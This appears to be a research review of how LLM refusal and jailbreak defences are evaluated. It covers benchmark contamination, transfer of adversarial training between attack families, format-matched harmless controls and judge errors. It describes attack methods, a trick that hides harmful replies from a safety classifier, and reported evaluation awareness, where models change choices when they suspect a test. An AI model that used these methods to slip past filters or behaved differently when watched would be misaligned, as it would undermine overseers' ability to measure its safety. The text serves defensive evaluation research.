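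Familiar data may have a smaller effect when the task stays the same. Neves and colleagues cite Fomin's *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which compared random splits with tests that hold out an entire dataset. The random splits inflated detectors' scores by up to 8.4 points on a 100-point scale. Holding out a whole dataset also changes the kind of prompt to some extent, so part of those 8.4 points may not be due to familiarity.

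### Hidden halves and renewable sets

Random assignment avoids the problem of difficulty. Suppose an evaluator writes 2,000 harmful requests, picks half of them at random to publish and keeps the rest hidden. The two halves are equally hard on average, so a model that has trained on neither should refuse both at about the same rate. The earlier formula for a gap then loses its difficulty term. With k as the contaminated share of the public requests, and m and g as the refusal rates with and without exposure, it becomes, apart from chance,

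R_public − R_hidden = k × (m − g).

The hidden half serves as the control, so the evaluator doesn't need a control model. But the formula assumes that training on the public half doesn't change how often the model refuses prompts in the hidden half. In practice, the same people wrote both halves in the same style, perhaps with near-duplicates. Training on the public half could easily raise refusals on the hidden half, through better recognition of harm or just familiar phrasing, and the difference would then understate the effect of exposure.

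AILuminate, the industry benchmark from which Galisai and colleagues took their requests, has both public and private prompts. A model's scores on the two sets are comparable only if both sets come from the same pool and are equally hard.

Instead of hiding a test, evaluators can replace it often. *Jailbreak Distillation* describes a method that makes this easy. The researchers started with the 200 standard behaviours in HarmBench and four small "development" models. For the single-message version, they used four published attack methods to turn each behaviour into many attack prompts, then tried the prompts on the development models. They kept 500 and ran them on ten other models. The table compares the results for three ways of choosing the 500 and for HarmBench's plain requests.

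| Test prompts | Average attack success rate | Behaviours covered | Pairs of models with clearly different scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HarmBench requests | 18.4% | 100% | 75.6% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 95% | 86.7% |
| Prompts that beat the most development models | 81.8% | 77.5% | 71.1% |
| Most successful prompts for each behaviour in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 84.4% |

The last column counts pairs whose 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap. Choosing only the most successful prompts gives the highest attack success rate but makes the test worse at distinguishing between models, because most of those prompts work on most models. It also leaves out more than a fifth of the behaviours.

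The researchers then rebuilt the benchmark without any of the original prompts. Of the 45 pairs of models, 41 stayed in the same order. An evaluator could therefore publish one edition and test later models on another. If a new model did far better on the published edition than on the fresh one, while older models found the two equally hard, it would probably have learned the published strings.

This kind of renewal changes only the attack strings. The behaviours still come from HarmBench and the attack methods are public, so a model that had memorised either could do well on every edition. A developer could also use the same method to produce training data. The benchmark contains no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Although the benchmark is a good check for memorised attack strings, it is a poor test of whether refusal generalises.

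### Developers' own tests

AI companies also test refusals on their own prompts and summarise the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic itself ran most of the evaluations in the card.

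The test prompts can change between models. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new threats. Fresh prompts reduce the risk of contamination, but they make it harder to compare a new model with an old one unless the company runs both on the same version of the tests.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and was better at avoiding unnecessary refusals. The requests came from real use of OpenAI's products and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Improvement on both measures suggests that the newer model is not just more cautious.

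Even so, the model may have been trained on private prompts from these sources, since conversations with users and successful red-team attacks are obvious material for safety training. The result is evidence of generalisation only if OpenAI kept the test prompts and close copies of them out of that training.

On September 9, 2026, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which of its alignment evaluations it had built after training. A reader would need the same information to interpret a private refusal score, although these evaluations did not test refusal. It would also help to know whether the developer had used the scores to choose between versions of the model, since that would make the test part of development.

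Keeping prompts private doesn't stop a model from noticing that they look like tests. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic's audits found signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this affect a choice, in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. The audits covered general behaviour, so the rate in refusal tests could be quite different. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If a model refuses more often when it suspects a test, a private set will overstate its safety even if every prompt is new.

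### The price of secrecy

Anyone can download a public test and look for mistakes, which is how Golchin and Wetter found that so much of AdvBench consists of near-duplicates. Outsiders can't check Young's 145 prompts this way, and the doubts about their labels come from a few examples in an appendix. Readers of Wedd's paper can't work out which figure for Trinity is right, because the scenarios and the models' replies are in a private repository.

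Wedd offers to show the scenarios to verified researchers who sign an agreement, and proposes that independent organisations hold private test sets and replace them periodically. Wedd wants those organisations to check that developers have not trained on the prompts. Checking this would require access to training data that companies now keep secret.

A private set may also stop being private the first time someone uses it. An evaluator who tests a commercial model has to send it the prompts, and the company may keep a copy. Wedd's scenarios went to models through two outside services, OpenRouter and Ollama Cloud. The scenarios were new to models released before Wedd wrote them in March 2026, but it is risky to assume the same about later models. An evaluator can avoid sending prompts to an outside company by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

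An evaluator could recover some of the lost scrutiny by keeping a set private while it is in use and releasing it, with the models' replies, once a replacement is ready. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the file at the start would let outsiders confirm later that nobody had changed the prompts after seeing the results. Outsiders would still find errors only after people had relied on the scores.

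## Does training on some attacks protect against others?

A private prompt can still use a kind of attack that the model trained on. To test whether refusal extends to new kinds, researchers train a model or filter on attacks they choose, then test it on others. Because they know what that training contained, they can avoid much of the guesswork about contamination. Results vary widely. Some training stopped nearly all attacks of kinds it had not included, but in one experiment it made a model more vulnerable to attacks closely related to those it had trained on.

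### Training against attacks

Adversarial training, described earlier, alternates between searching for attacks that work on the model and updating the model to resist them. In symbols, the developer wants parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over a in A of loss(θ, a(x)) ].

Here x is a harmful request, a(x) is the same request inside an attack, and the loss is high when the model helps. The inner maximum covers only A, the set of attacks that the search can find, so the formula does not reward resistance to other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues searched only for optimised strings, and their model, R2D2, still answered nearly every harmful request written in the past tense.

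Latent adversarial training moves the search inside the model. As a model reads a prompt, each layer represents the text as lists of numbers, known as activations. The search leaves the words alone and looks for a small change δ to the activations h(x) that leads to a harmful reply:

min over θ of the average over x of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, h(x) + δ) ],

where ε limits the size of the change. The developer doesn't have to think of any particular attack. If two unfamiliar attacks disturb the activations in similar ways, training against that disturbance could protect against both. A new attack may still cause a larger change than the search allowed.

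Both methods need a search throughout training. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler alternative that needs no search. The experiments below all train on fixed sets of examples, so they test whether protection transfers between attacks, but not whether searching during training would improve it.

### What a family holdout must exclude

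Leaving attacks out of training by name is not enough to show that a defence protects against different kinds of attack. In its main test, *AttentionSwitch* trained its defence on plain harmful requests, human-written jailbreaks and the 2023 suffix attack, then tested it on six further attacks. Five of the six use a model's gradients to search for strings of tokens, as the suffix attack does, and one of those five is the suffix attack itself, optimised over several requests and models at once. Only PAIR uses a clearly different method, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the replies.

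Attacks from separate families can also use the same techniques. Peng and colleagues tested their filter on altered versions of six attack strategies. The altered version of PAIR adds translation, misspellings and random characters. Another of the six strategies already uses those changes, so the filter could have learned to catch them from its training examples.

Test payloads also need to differ substantially from training payloads. Peng and colleagues drew separate random samples of AdvBench for training and testing, but AdvBench has so many near-duplicates that some test requests probably had a close match in the training sample.

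Researchers should also choose settings without using the held-out attacks. *AttentionSwitch* tuned its settings on a validation set that included human-written jailbreaks and suffix attacks, then used the same settings for a version trained only on plain requests. The effect is probably small, because the validation prompts could influence only a few numbers.

The base model's earlier training is the hardest part to control. Researchers usually start from released chat models, which may already have been trained on published jailbreaks. An attack family left out of the new training may therefore have appeared in the earlier training, and a defence that only strengthens existing refusals will seem to generalise to it. A fully controlled test would need a model whose entire training data is known.

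### One example of each attack

Peng and colleagues built their filter from Llama Guard 2, a small model that screened prompts to three chat models. For each of the six strategies, another language model attempted 1,000 imitations of one successful attack, using other harmful payloads. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these imitations and an equal number of benign prompts.

| Test attacks | Average fall in success rate |
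|---|---|
| The six strategies as seen in training, with new requests | 99.6% |
| Altered versions of the six strategies, with new requests | 93.6% |
| Strategies absent from training | not tested |

The last row is the relevant one for transfer between attack families. The second row is a poor guide to such transfer because the altered attacks keep the original idea. Despite weekly retraining, Piet and colleagues' detector caught very few attacks from two families that were absent from its training data.

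Much of the protection came from the generated imitations. When the researchers repeated the single example of each strategy instead, the average attack success rate across both test sets was 12 percent. With 1,000 attempted imitations per strategy, it was about 1.3 percent. So the filter needed only one real example of each strategy, but it trained on thousands of generated ones. This complicates any holdout, because the generator may produce variants that the researchers meant to reserve for the test.

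Refusals of ordinary conversations rose only slightly. However, the benign training and test prompts both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues suspect that this overlap helped keep refusals low. Ordinary conversations also seldom resemble jailbreaks, so the test provides little evidence about refusals of harmless prompts that do.

### Training without any jailbreaks

*AttentionSwitch* gives cleaner evidence on transfer. The defence rescales selected attention heads without changing the model's own weights. The researchers trained separate versions, each on 15 harmful prompts of one kind and 15 benign ones, then tested each version on 235 new prompts for each of nine kinds of attack. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that the models rejected, averaged over five open models.

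| Harmful prompts in training | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | Suffix attack | PAIR | All nine kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 90.4 | 57.2 | 69.5 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| Plain requests only | 99.3 | 94.4 | 95.6 | 93.8 | 96.4 |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 99.8 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| Suffix attack only | 99.1 | 93.7 | 98.1 | 92.3 | 97.2 |

Models trained on plain requests alone rejected an average of 96.44 percent of attacks, compared with 96.58 percent when the 15 harmful prompts came from all three kinds. The difference is too small to mean anything, since repeating the three-kind training with three random seeds gave 96.74 percent. The undefended models already rejected 71 percent of the attacks, so a fairer measure is the share of the remaining attacks that the defence stopped, which was about seven-eighths with plain requests alone.

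The kind of training prompt mattered somewhat. Training on human-written jailbreaks protected better against PAIR (98.5 percent) than training on the suffix attack did (92.3 percent). PAIR's prompts are also in ordinary language, so they resemble the human-written jailbreaks more than the suffix attack's near-gibberish strings.

Fifteen plain requests are very unlikely to have taught a model what harm is. The researchers paired them with refusals in the style each model already used, so the defence probably strengthened a response learned in earlier safety training. This would fit Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives, in which a model may detect harm but comply because its other training outweighs its safety training. The experiment can't show whether the response depends on the harm in a request or on its alarming words.

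Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, also trained without jailbreaks, but their best methods worked on the harmful answer as well as the request. Ordinary refusal training makes a refusal more likely. "Unlearning" also makes the harmful answer less likely. One version minimises

α × L_harm + γ × L_refuse + L_keep,

where L_refuse rewards refusing harmful requests, L_keep rewards normal replies to ordinary ones, and α and γ are weights. The new term is

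L_harm = −log σ(−β × log [P_new(answer) / P_old(answer)]).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the term responds. L_harm is large when the new model is more likely than the old one to write the harmful answer, and it shrinks towards zero as the new model becomes less likely to write it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Circuit Breaker, which changes the model's activations so that its internal representation of a harmful answer no longer resembles the original.

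Two models were trained on 100 HarmBench requests mixed with 1,000 ordinary conversations, then tested on another 100 HarmBench requests. The attack figures below are averages over five kinds of jailbreak that were absent from the training data. The refusal figures come from 250 harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming phrases.

| Training | Mistral 7B: attacks that succeeded | Mistral 7B: harmless prompts refused | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks that succeeded | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless prompts refused |
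|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations only | 84.0% | 2.8% | 79.8% | 4.0% |
| Refusals added | 67.7% | 5.6% | 71.5% | 4.4% |
| Circuit Breaker | 7.1% | 10.0% | 3.6% | 5.2% |
| Unlearning with refusals | 7.3% | 7.2% | 4.2% | 29.6% |

The first row may exaggerate the models' original weakness, because fine-tuning on harmless conversations can erode safety. This does not affect the comparison between the other rows. All three methods used the same 100 harmful requests, but refusal training transferred poorly and the other two transferred well.

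Zhang and colleagues argue that training on some attacks can protect against others because attacks differ much more than the answers they are designed to get. Attackers disguise their requests in different ways but want similar harmful content, often with similar steps and opening phrases. In the models' internal representations, harmful answers formed a cluster separate from harmless ones. Training that suppresses some of these harmful answers can therefore affect others, and a new family of attacks may still lead to a familiar kind of answer.

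The same explanation limits what the result shows about refusal. A model that can no longer write harmful answers will have a low attack success rate even if it never recognises a harmful request. PAIR remained the most successful of the five attacks, with success rates of 7 to 26 percent for the last two methods in the table. Many of the failures involved open-ended requests that draw on no single body of knowledge, such as a request for a post arguing that disabled people burden the economy.

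### Training for the same response with and without an attack

Irpan and colleagues' consistency training starts from requests that a model already refuses when they are plain. The developer wraps each request in a jailbreak and trains the model to respond as it did to the plain version. In one form, the model learns to reproduce its own earlier refusal. In the other, training brings the activations for the jailbreak closer to those for the plain request by minimising

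average over layers and positions of ‖h_new(jailbreak) − h_old(plain)‖².

The average covers only the text that the two prompts share at the end.

The training requests came from HarmBench. The researchers kept only cases where the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbreak version, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. The harmful test requests came from other collections, ClearHarm and WildguardTest. The harmless test requests came from XSTest and a part of WildJailbreak containing harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

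| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks that succeeded | WildguardTest attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Trained on its refusals | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Trained on its activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4% | 55.5% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
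| Trained on its refusals | 11.0% | 18.4% | 93.0% | 89.4% |
| Trained on its activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 94.2% | 100.0% |

The training and test payloads came from separate collections, so this is a reasonable test of new payloads. It is a weaker test of new attacks, because the researchers mixed jailbreaks used in training with unseen ones and reported only the combined results. If a share u of the ClearHarm attacks was unseen, the success rate of the unseen attacks could be as high as 2.9/u percent for Gemini trained on its refusals. That is 5.8 percent if half were unseen and 29 percent if a tenth were.

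### Where protection did not carry over

Kim, Park and Choi (2026) report the clearest failure in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*. They studied one family of attacks in nine categories and fine-tuned a Llama model to immediately refuse attacks from some of them. The model clearly improved on only one of the categories in its training data. Of the other categories, it improved on one and became more vulnerable to most. The same approach raised the attack success rate on Qwen3-4B, a model that tends to reinterpret a harmful request as something safe instead of refusing outright.

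Kim and colleagues think the Llama model learned a shortcut. One category has distinctive wording that the model could associate with refusal, while the wording of others is common in harmless text. This would be a narrow form of cue-based refusal. The held-out categories belong to the same family as the training categories, so the test should have been easier than one that held out a whole family.

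But a test of transfer needs training that works on its own examples first. One simple measure is

transfer = fall in success on held-out attacks / fall in success on training attacks.

The ratio is 93.6/99.6, or 0.94, for Peng and colleagues' altered strategies. It means little for most of Kim and colleagues' categories, because the denominator is close to zero. Kim and colleagues' result is good evidence that this kind of refusal training can fail, but much weaker evidence that successful training would not transfer.

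Kirch and colleagues looked inside models for features shared by different attacks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, and recorded each model's activations at the end of the prompt. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these activations whether an attack would succeed. On new attempts that used methods from the training data, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time for three models and at least 70 percent for two others.

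Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful attack methods and held out one at a time. Average accuracy on the held-out method was between 41 and 64 percent for four of the five models, depending on the type of probe. These averages appear to include one result with nothing held out, so the true figures may be slightly lower. The fifth model, Ministral 8B, which they describe as having no safety fine-tuning, averaged 74 to 79 percent. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features, though they allow that attacks may share features their probes cannot detect.

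Accuracy below 50 percent may also mean that the probe's threshold is wrong for the new attack method. A probe that has learned nothing useful should score about 50 percent when successes and failures are equally common. But attack methods differ in their success rates, so a threshold set on other methods may be too high or too low for a new one. The probe could then get most predictions wrong while still ranking the more dangerous prompts above the less dangerous ones. A measure that ignores the threshold would show whether this happened.

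The study also found evidence of transfer. Kirch and colleagues used their probes to adjust activations while the models answered 100 plain harmful requests from a different collection. Average compliance fell from 21.0 to 4.8 percent with the most effective type of probe. Fine-tuning the models on the same jailbreak data instead lowered it to 11.8 percent. The probes had therefore learned something from jailbreaks that was useful on requests without them, even though they could not reliably predict which new attacks would succeed.

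### Why the results differ

The variety of the training data explains part of the difference. Peng and colleagues' filter improved greatly with more imitations, while Kim and colleagues' model seems to have relied on the wording of a single category. But variety can't be essential for every method, since 15 plain requests were enough for the *AttentionSwitch* defence.

The source of the refusals may matter too. *AttentionSwitch* and consistency training both used refusals that the model already gave, whereas Kim and colleagues imposed an abrupt refusal that did not suit Qwen. Irpan and colleagues tested a version of this idea by training some models on refusals from an older model, which in some cases worked better than the model's own. For Gemma 3 4B, the older model's refusals cut the attack success rate on ClearHarm from 88.8 to 3.9 percent, while its own refusals cut it to 33.7 percent.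 Unfamiliar refusals alone therefore do not explain a failure to transfer.

A more promising explanation is the distance between the test prompts and the training examples. Attack families are only a rough guide to that distance. A plain request and the same request followed by gibberish belong to different families, but a model may represent them similarly. Two attacks from the same family can be further apart than these if one hides the request in an unfamiliar code.

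In a seminar talk, *On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training*, Wang (2026) proposed a direct test of whether training on some attacks protects against others. The plan is to fine-tune three open models on small subsets of WildJailbreak, which has more than 80,000 examples, starting from 47 prompts with many close neighbours. Refusal is then tested on 2,999 other prompts at varied distances. Distance is calculated from each model's own numerical representations of the prompts, after reducing the number of dimensions.

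If refusals rose only near the training examples, the model would have learned something local, such as a template or a group of phrases. If they rose at every distance, the model might have learned to recognise harm, or it might have become more likely to refuse any prompt. Testing harmless prompts at the same distances would distinguish between these explanations. Distance is an imperfect measure of how similar attacks are, because a model's representation may place prompts close together when they share a topic or style, even if their attacks work quite differently.

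Distance from the training requests would also help reconcile *AttentionSwitch* with the probe study. Many of the *AttentionSwitch* attacks add text to a readable request, so they may stay close to the plain requests in training. Some of Kirch and colleagues' 35 methods change the spelling or form of the request itself. Nobody has yet measured both collections on the same scale, so this explanation is a guess.

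### When a model refuses more of everything

A model can do well on any family holdout by refusing nearly all prompts, so a high rejection rate alone does not show that it has generalised. *AttentionSwitch* also tested ordinary fine-tuning of all the model's weights on its 30 examples. The resulting models rejected 96.1 percent of attacks, almost as many as the defence did, but gave helpful replies to only 24.6 percent of ordinary benign prompts. Four of the five models also fell to about 24 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 percent.

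Zhang and colleagues' refusal training had the opposite outcome, with few extra refusals of harmless prompts but little protection against jailbreaks. Their training data included 1,000 ordinary conversations, compared with 15 benign prompts in *AttentionSwitch*. The experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that some apparent transfer disappears once the training data include enough benign examples to keep the model answering harmless prompts. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a similar trade-off between protection and over-refusal when they varied the share of past-tense refusals in their data.

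Less extreme cases need a measure that accounts for both errors, such as the statistic d′ introduced earlier, which compares refusals of harmful and harmless prompts. The following calculation compares harmful prompts with harmless ones that look like jailbreaks, using Irpan and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash trained on its own refusals. It counts every failed attack as a refusal.

| Harmful test prompts | d′ before training | d′ after training |
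|---|---|---|
| ClearHarm | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| WildguardTest | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The model became better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones on ClearHarm but not on WildguardTest. Its attack success rate on WildguardTest still fell from 47.2 to 8.4 percent, but a greater readiness to refuse could account for that entire fall. The estimate of d′, which measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless prompts, is rough. The model refused only about two of the 105 harmless prompts before training, and one refusal more or fewer would change d′ noticeably.

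The results for Gemma 3 27B were more encouraging. After the same training, it answered as many XSTest prompts as before, and its d′ rose on both sets of attacks, from 1.2 to 2.5 on ClearHarm and from 1.8 to 2.1 on WildguardTest. A common way to reduce excessive refusal is to add harmless prompts that the model should answer to the training data. Irpan and colleagues did not do this. They expect it would help, but did not test whether the model would keep its protection against attacks.

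*AttentionSwitch* reports only a small rise in mistaken refusals. Across the five models, the version trained on plain requests refused 10.3 percent of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 8.6 percent without the defence. But XSTest prompts have no jailbreak templates, so these results do not show how the defence affects harmless requests in an elaborate role play.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows about a defence can keep changing an attack until it gets through. A fixed holdout contains only attacks written beforehand, so a defence's score on it is an upper bound on how well the defence would do against such an attacker.

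Let r(x, a) be 1 if the model resists attack a on request x, and 0 if it does not. Let T be the attacks in the holdout and A all the attacks available to the attacker, including those in T. For every request,

min over a in A of r(x, a) ≤ average over a in T of r(x, a).

The left side is 0 if even one available attack works, while the right side falls only in proportion to the share of holdout attacks that work. Averaging over requests preserves the inequality. Apart from sampling and judging errors, a holdout score of 95 percent therefore means that a persistent attacker would fail on at most 95 percent of requests, and possibly far fewer. The bound assumes that the attacker can use every attack in the holdout and has time to try them, so an unskilled or impatient attacker might succeed less often than the holdout score implies.

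In *AttentionSwitch*, the defence trained on plain requests rejected 94.7 percent of the fixed suffix and PAIR prompts. When the researchers ran the same two methods directly against the defended models, the average rejection rate fell to 85.2 percent, so the share of successful attacks nearly tripled. The undefended models scored the same in both tests, which suggests that the fixed prompts came from attacks on those models.

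The drop varied a great deal between models. DeepSeek and Gemma had fairly similar rejection rates on the fixed prompts, at 92.8 and 97.5 percent. Against the suffix attack, DeepSeek's rate fell to 71.5 percent, while Gemma's barely changed, at 97.0 percent.

Even 85.2 percent is an upper bound, because the researchers tried only two methods and designed neither to exploit how this defence works. Circuit Breaker did well on Zhang and colleagues' held-out attacks, but according to Peng and colleagues, people publicly broke it within hours of its release.

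## Controls and sample sizes for a refusal holdout

A high refusal rate on disguised harmful requests can mean that a model recognises the harm despite the disguise, or that it refuses anything in that disguise. Testing it on harmless requests in the same disguise would show which, but few studies of attacks do this. For *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) read eleven papers on attacks that transform the text of a request, for example with a cipher. Only one reported a false-positive rate for harmless text in the same form.

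### Harmless requests in the attack's format

Zhang and colleagues ran this check on four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. They used JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless counterparts on matching themes. The encoding swapped some letters for look-alikes from another alphabet, and the researchers used a template to tell the model that the request was encoded.

Llama 3.1 8B refused 99 percent of the encoded harmful requests, which fits either explanation. But it also refused 99 percent of the encoded harmless requests, compared with 10 percent of the same requests in plain text, so its refusal rate under this encoding did not depend on whether the request was harmful.

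The researchers summarise this with the harm gap:

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests.

The gap between Llama's refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests fell from 82 points in plain text to zero when the requests were encoded. Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 percent of the encoded harmful requests and 30 percent of the harmless ones, a gap of 61 points. On a benchmark with only harmful prompts, Llama would score 8 points higher than Qwen and appear safer.

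A separate run added the template to ordinary, unencoded text. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused in that run.

| Model | Plain text: harmful | Plain text: harmless | Template only: harmful | Template only: harmless | Template and encoding: harmful | Template and encoding: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93 | 10 | 99 | 83 | 98 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93 | 11 | 92 | 12 | 88 | 33 |
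| Tülu 3 8B | 96 | 16 | 98 | 46 | 93 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B | 37 | 1 | 60 | 12 | 91 | 64 |

Most of Llama's mistaken refusals came from the template alone, with no letters changed, while Qwen's came from the altered letters. An evaluator who compared only plain and encoded text would have attributed both to the encoding. The models could decode most of the prompts, and could decode harmful and harmless ones about equally well, so misreading doesn't explain the difference.

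The effect also depends on the encoding. With a second encoding, Llama refused 59 percent of harmful requests and 41 percent of harmless ones. Mistral could not read this encoding and refused every request, harmful or harmless, so a test with only harmful requests would have given it a perfect score.

Harmless prompts can also reveal improvements. Between the first and last released stages of Tülu 3's post-training, the model's refusal rate on encoded harmful requests fell from 99 to 94 percent, which could be chance. Meanwhile, its harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points because it refused far fewer harmless requests.

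The harm gap also has a weakness: it is a difference between percentages, so it can give a different impression of a model than d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier. Under the first encoding, Mistral's gap fell only from 37 to 28 points, and the researchers could not distinguish that fall from chance. The d′ calculated from the same figures fell from about 2.0 to 1.0, though the first value is rough because it rests on a single mistaken refusal in 100.

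Benign twins also work for other disguises, such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) used harmless WildJailbreak prompts that imitate these jailbreaks. An 8-billion-parameter model refused them in 17.5 percent of its sampled replies.

### Errors in judging replies

Zhang and colleagues also found errors in their judges. One judge, meant to detect successful jailbreaks, flagged 61 to 70 percent of replies to harmless requests that contained no attack, because it was detecting whether the model had helped. The team therefore published no attack success rates.

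Models sometimes respond to encoded text by repeating it, and the instructions for their refusal judge counted these echoes as refusals. Two other models rechecked a sample and classified 49 and 63 percent of the judge's refusals as echoes or irrelevant replies. Leaving out the echoes barely changed Llama's harm gap, so that result stands. The researchers excluded two other encodings from the comparison because the gap changed too much on most models.

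Six of the twelve faults they list in their own measurements made models look safer. They suggest this is because a broken safety test tends to show no successful attacks, and nobody investigates a good result. Errors can also make models look less safe. In Wedd's robotics test, for example, the keyword scoring counted empty replies as compliance.

Stock refusal phrases can mislead a judge even when the rest of the reply is harmful. Feng, Zang and colleagues examined the training data of WildGuard, a classifier that many researchers use as a judge, in *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026). The data contained 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, and none was labelled "harmful". A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat a refusal phrase as a sign that the reply is safe.

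Feng and colleagues added a refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful replies, leaving the harmful content in place. They tried three such sentences on each reply, and at least one changed the WildGuard classifier's verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7 percent of the replies. Three control sentences, including a fact about Paris, did so for 0.7 percent. WildGuard had caught 67.4 percent of the original replies, so the refusal sentences hid more than half of the harmful replies it had caught. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe replies had failure rates of about 5 percent, close to their rates with the control sentences.

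This error could look like memorisation. A model that had learned to open its reply to a published attack with a stock refusal might still help, and the judge would score the reply as safe. On an unfamiliar attack, the same model might help without the refusal, and the judge would score the reply as harmful. Feng and colleagues edited the replies themselves, so their result doesn't show how often models do this on their own.

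Other audits have mostly found that judges overstate the success of attacks. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people checked 97 verdicts by Llama Guard 3. Both considered five of the "compliant" replies safe, and they found no errors in the other direction. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false positives separately because they directly inflate the attack success rate.

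*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 6,642 replies and found that the judges' accuracy was close to chance on average and varied with the attack, the model and the topic. The human labels cover only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so most of the easy cases, such as plain refusals, are missing. Judges would therefore look better on a full set of replies, but the variation is still a serious problem for any comparison between kinds of attack.

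A little algebra shows why. Let s be the share of real refusals that the judge counts as refusals, and f the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as refusals. Then

measured refusal rate = f + (s − f) × true refusal rate.

If s and f are the same for two groups of prompts, the measured difference between the groups is the true difference multiplied by s − f. If s or f differs between the groups, the judge can produce a measured difference where no true difference exists.

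### Same data, different failures

Even a correctly judged failure may be an accident of one training run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 base models of 1 billion parameters each, which other researchers had pretrained on 25 data recipes (collections of text filtered and mixed in particular ways) with three random seeds per recipe. They gave every base model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models.

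They collected 20 replies from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they correlated the non-refusal rates across prompts, correcting for the noise from having only 20 replies per prompt. They also took the prompts where at least 90% of a model's replies were non-refusals and checked how often a second model did equally badly on them.

| What the two models share | Correlation between prompts' results | Prompts that reliably beat one model and also reliably beat the other |
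|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, different runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Repeating pretraining on the same data changed the pattern of failures, and using new data as well added far less change. Reusing the same random seed hardly made the patterns more similar, with a correlation of 0.844. GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and the tiny differences that result appear to be enough to make two runs diverge.

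One failure on a new attack is therefore very weak evidence about the training data. Suppose an attack reliably beats model A, whose data are known, and also reliably beats model B. The probability of this second result is about 60.9 percent if B was trained on the same data and 58.7 percent if it was not. The result therefore raises the odds that B was trained on the same data by a factor of only 60.9/58.7, or 1.04. Results on many prompts together provide more evidence. Using results on 3,211 prompts, the researchers identified the data recipe for 24 of 50 models, compared with about two expected from guessing.

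They had also removed prompts that shared many eight-word phrases with the safety training data. The models therefore differed on attacks that did not appear in that data, at least in similar wording. When one model refuses such an attack and another does not, we can explain the difference without assuming that the first had memorised the attack.

Exposure to a particular attack may still matter. The recipes differed in their general web text, and the experiment did not vary whether safety training contained a given attack string. Models with 1 billion parameters may also be less consistent than larger ones.

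The data recipe affected how often a model failed more than which prompts it failed on. It accounted for 49 percent of the variation in overall failure rates, though the confidence interval runs from 12 to 70 percent. Even so, comparing one model from each of two recipes ranked the recipes in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe.

Attack rankings were also unstable. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25.3 percent of comparisons with a model from another pretraining run on the same data. It reversed in only 2.2 percent when the pretraining run was the same and the safety training was redone.

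The study used WildGuard as its judge, and human reviewers who checked 383 replies found that it made many errors. WildGuard labelled 54.9 percent of replies as compliance, while the reviewers labelled 29.7 percent that way. A smaller comparison using human labels on four models still showed more agreement within a pretraining run than between runs, so WildGuard's errors probably did not produce the main result.

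### Crossing published attacks with rewording

An evaluator can separate the effect of familiar wording from the ordinary effect of rewording by testing four groups of prompts, or cells. The refusal rates in this example are invented.

| Attacks | Original wording | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 95% | 70% | 25 points |
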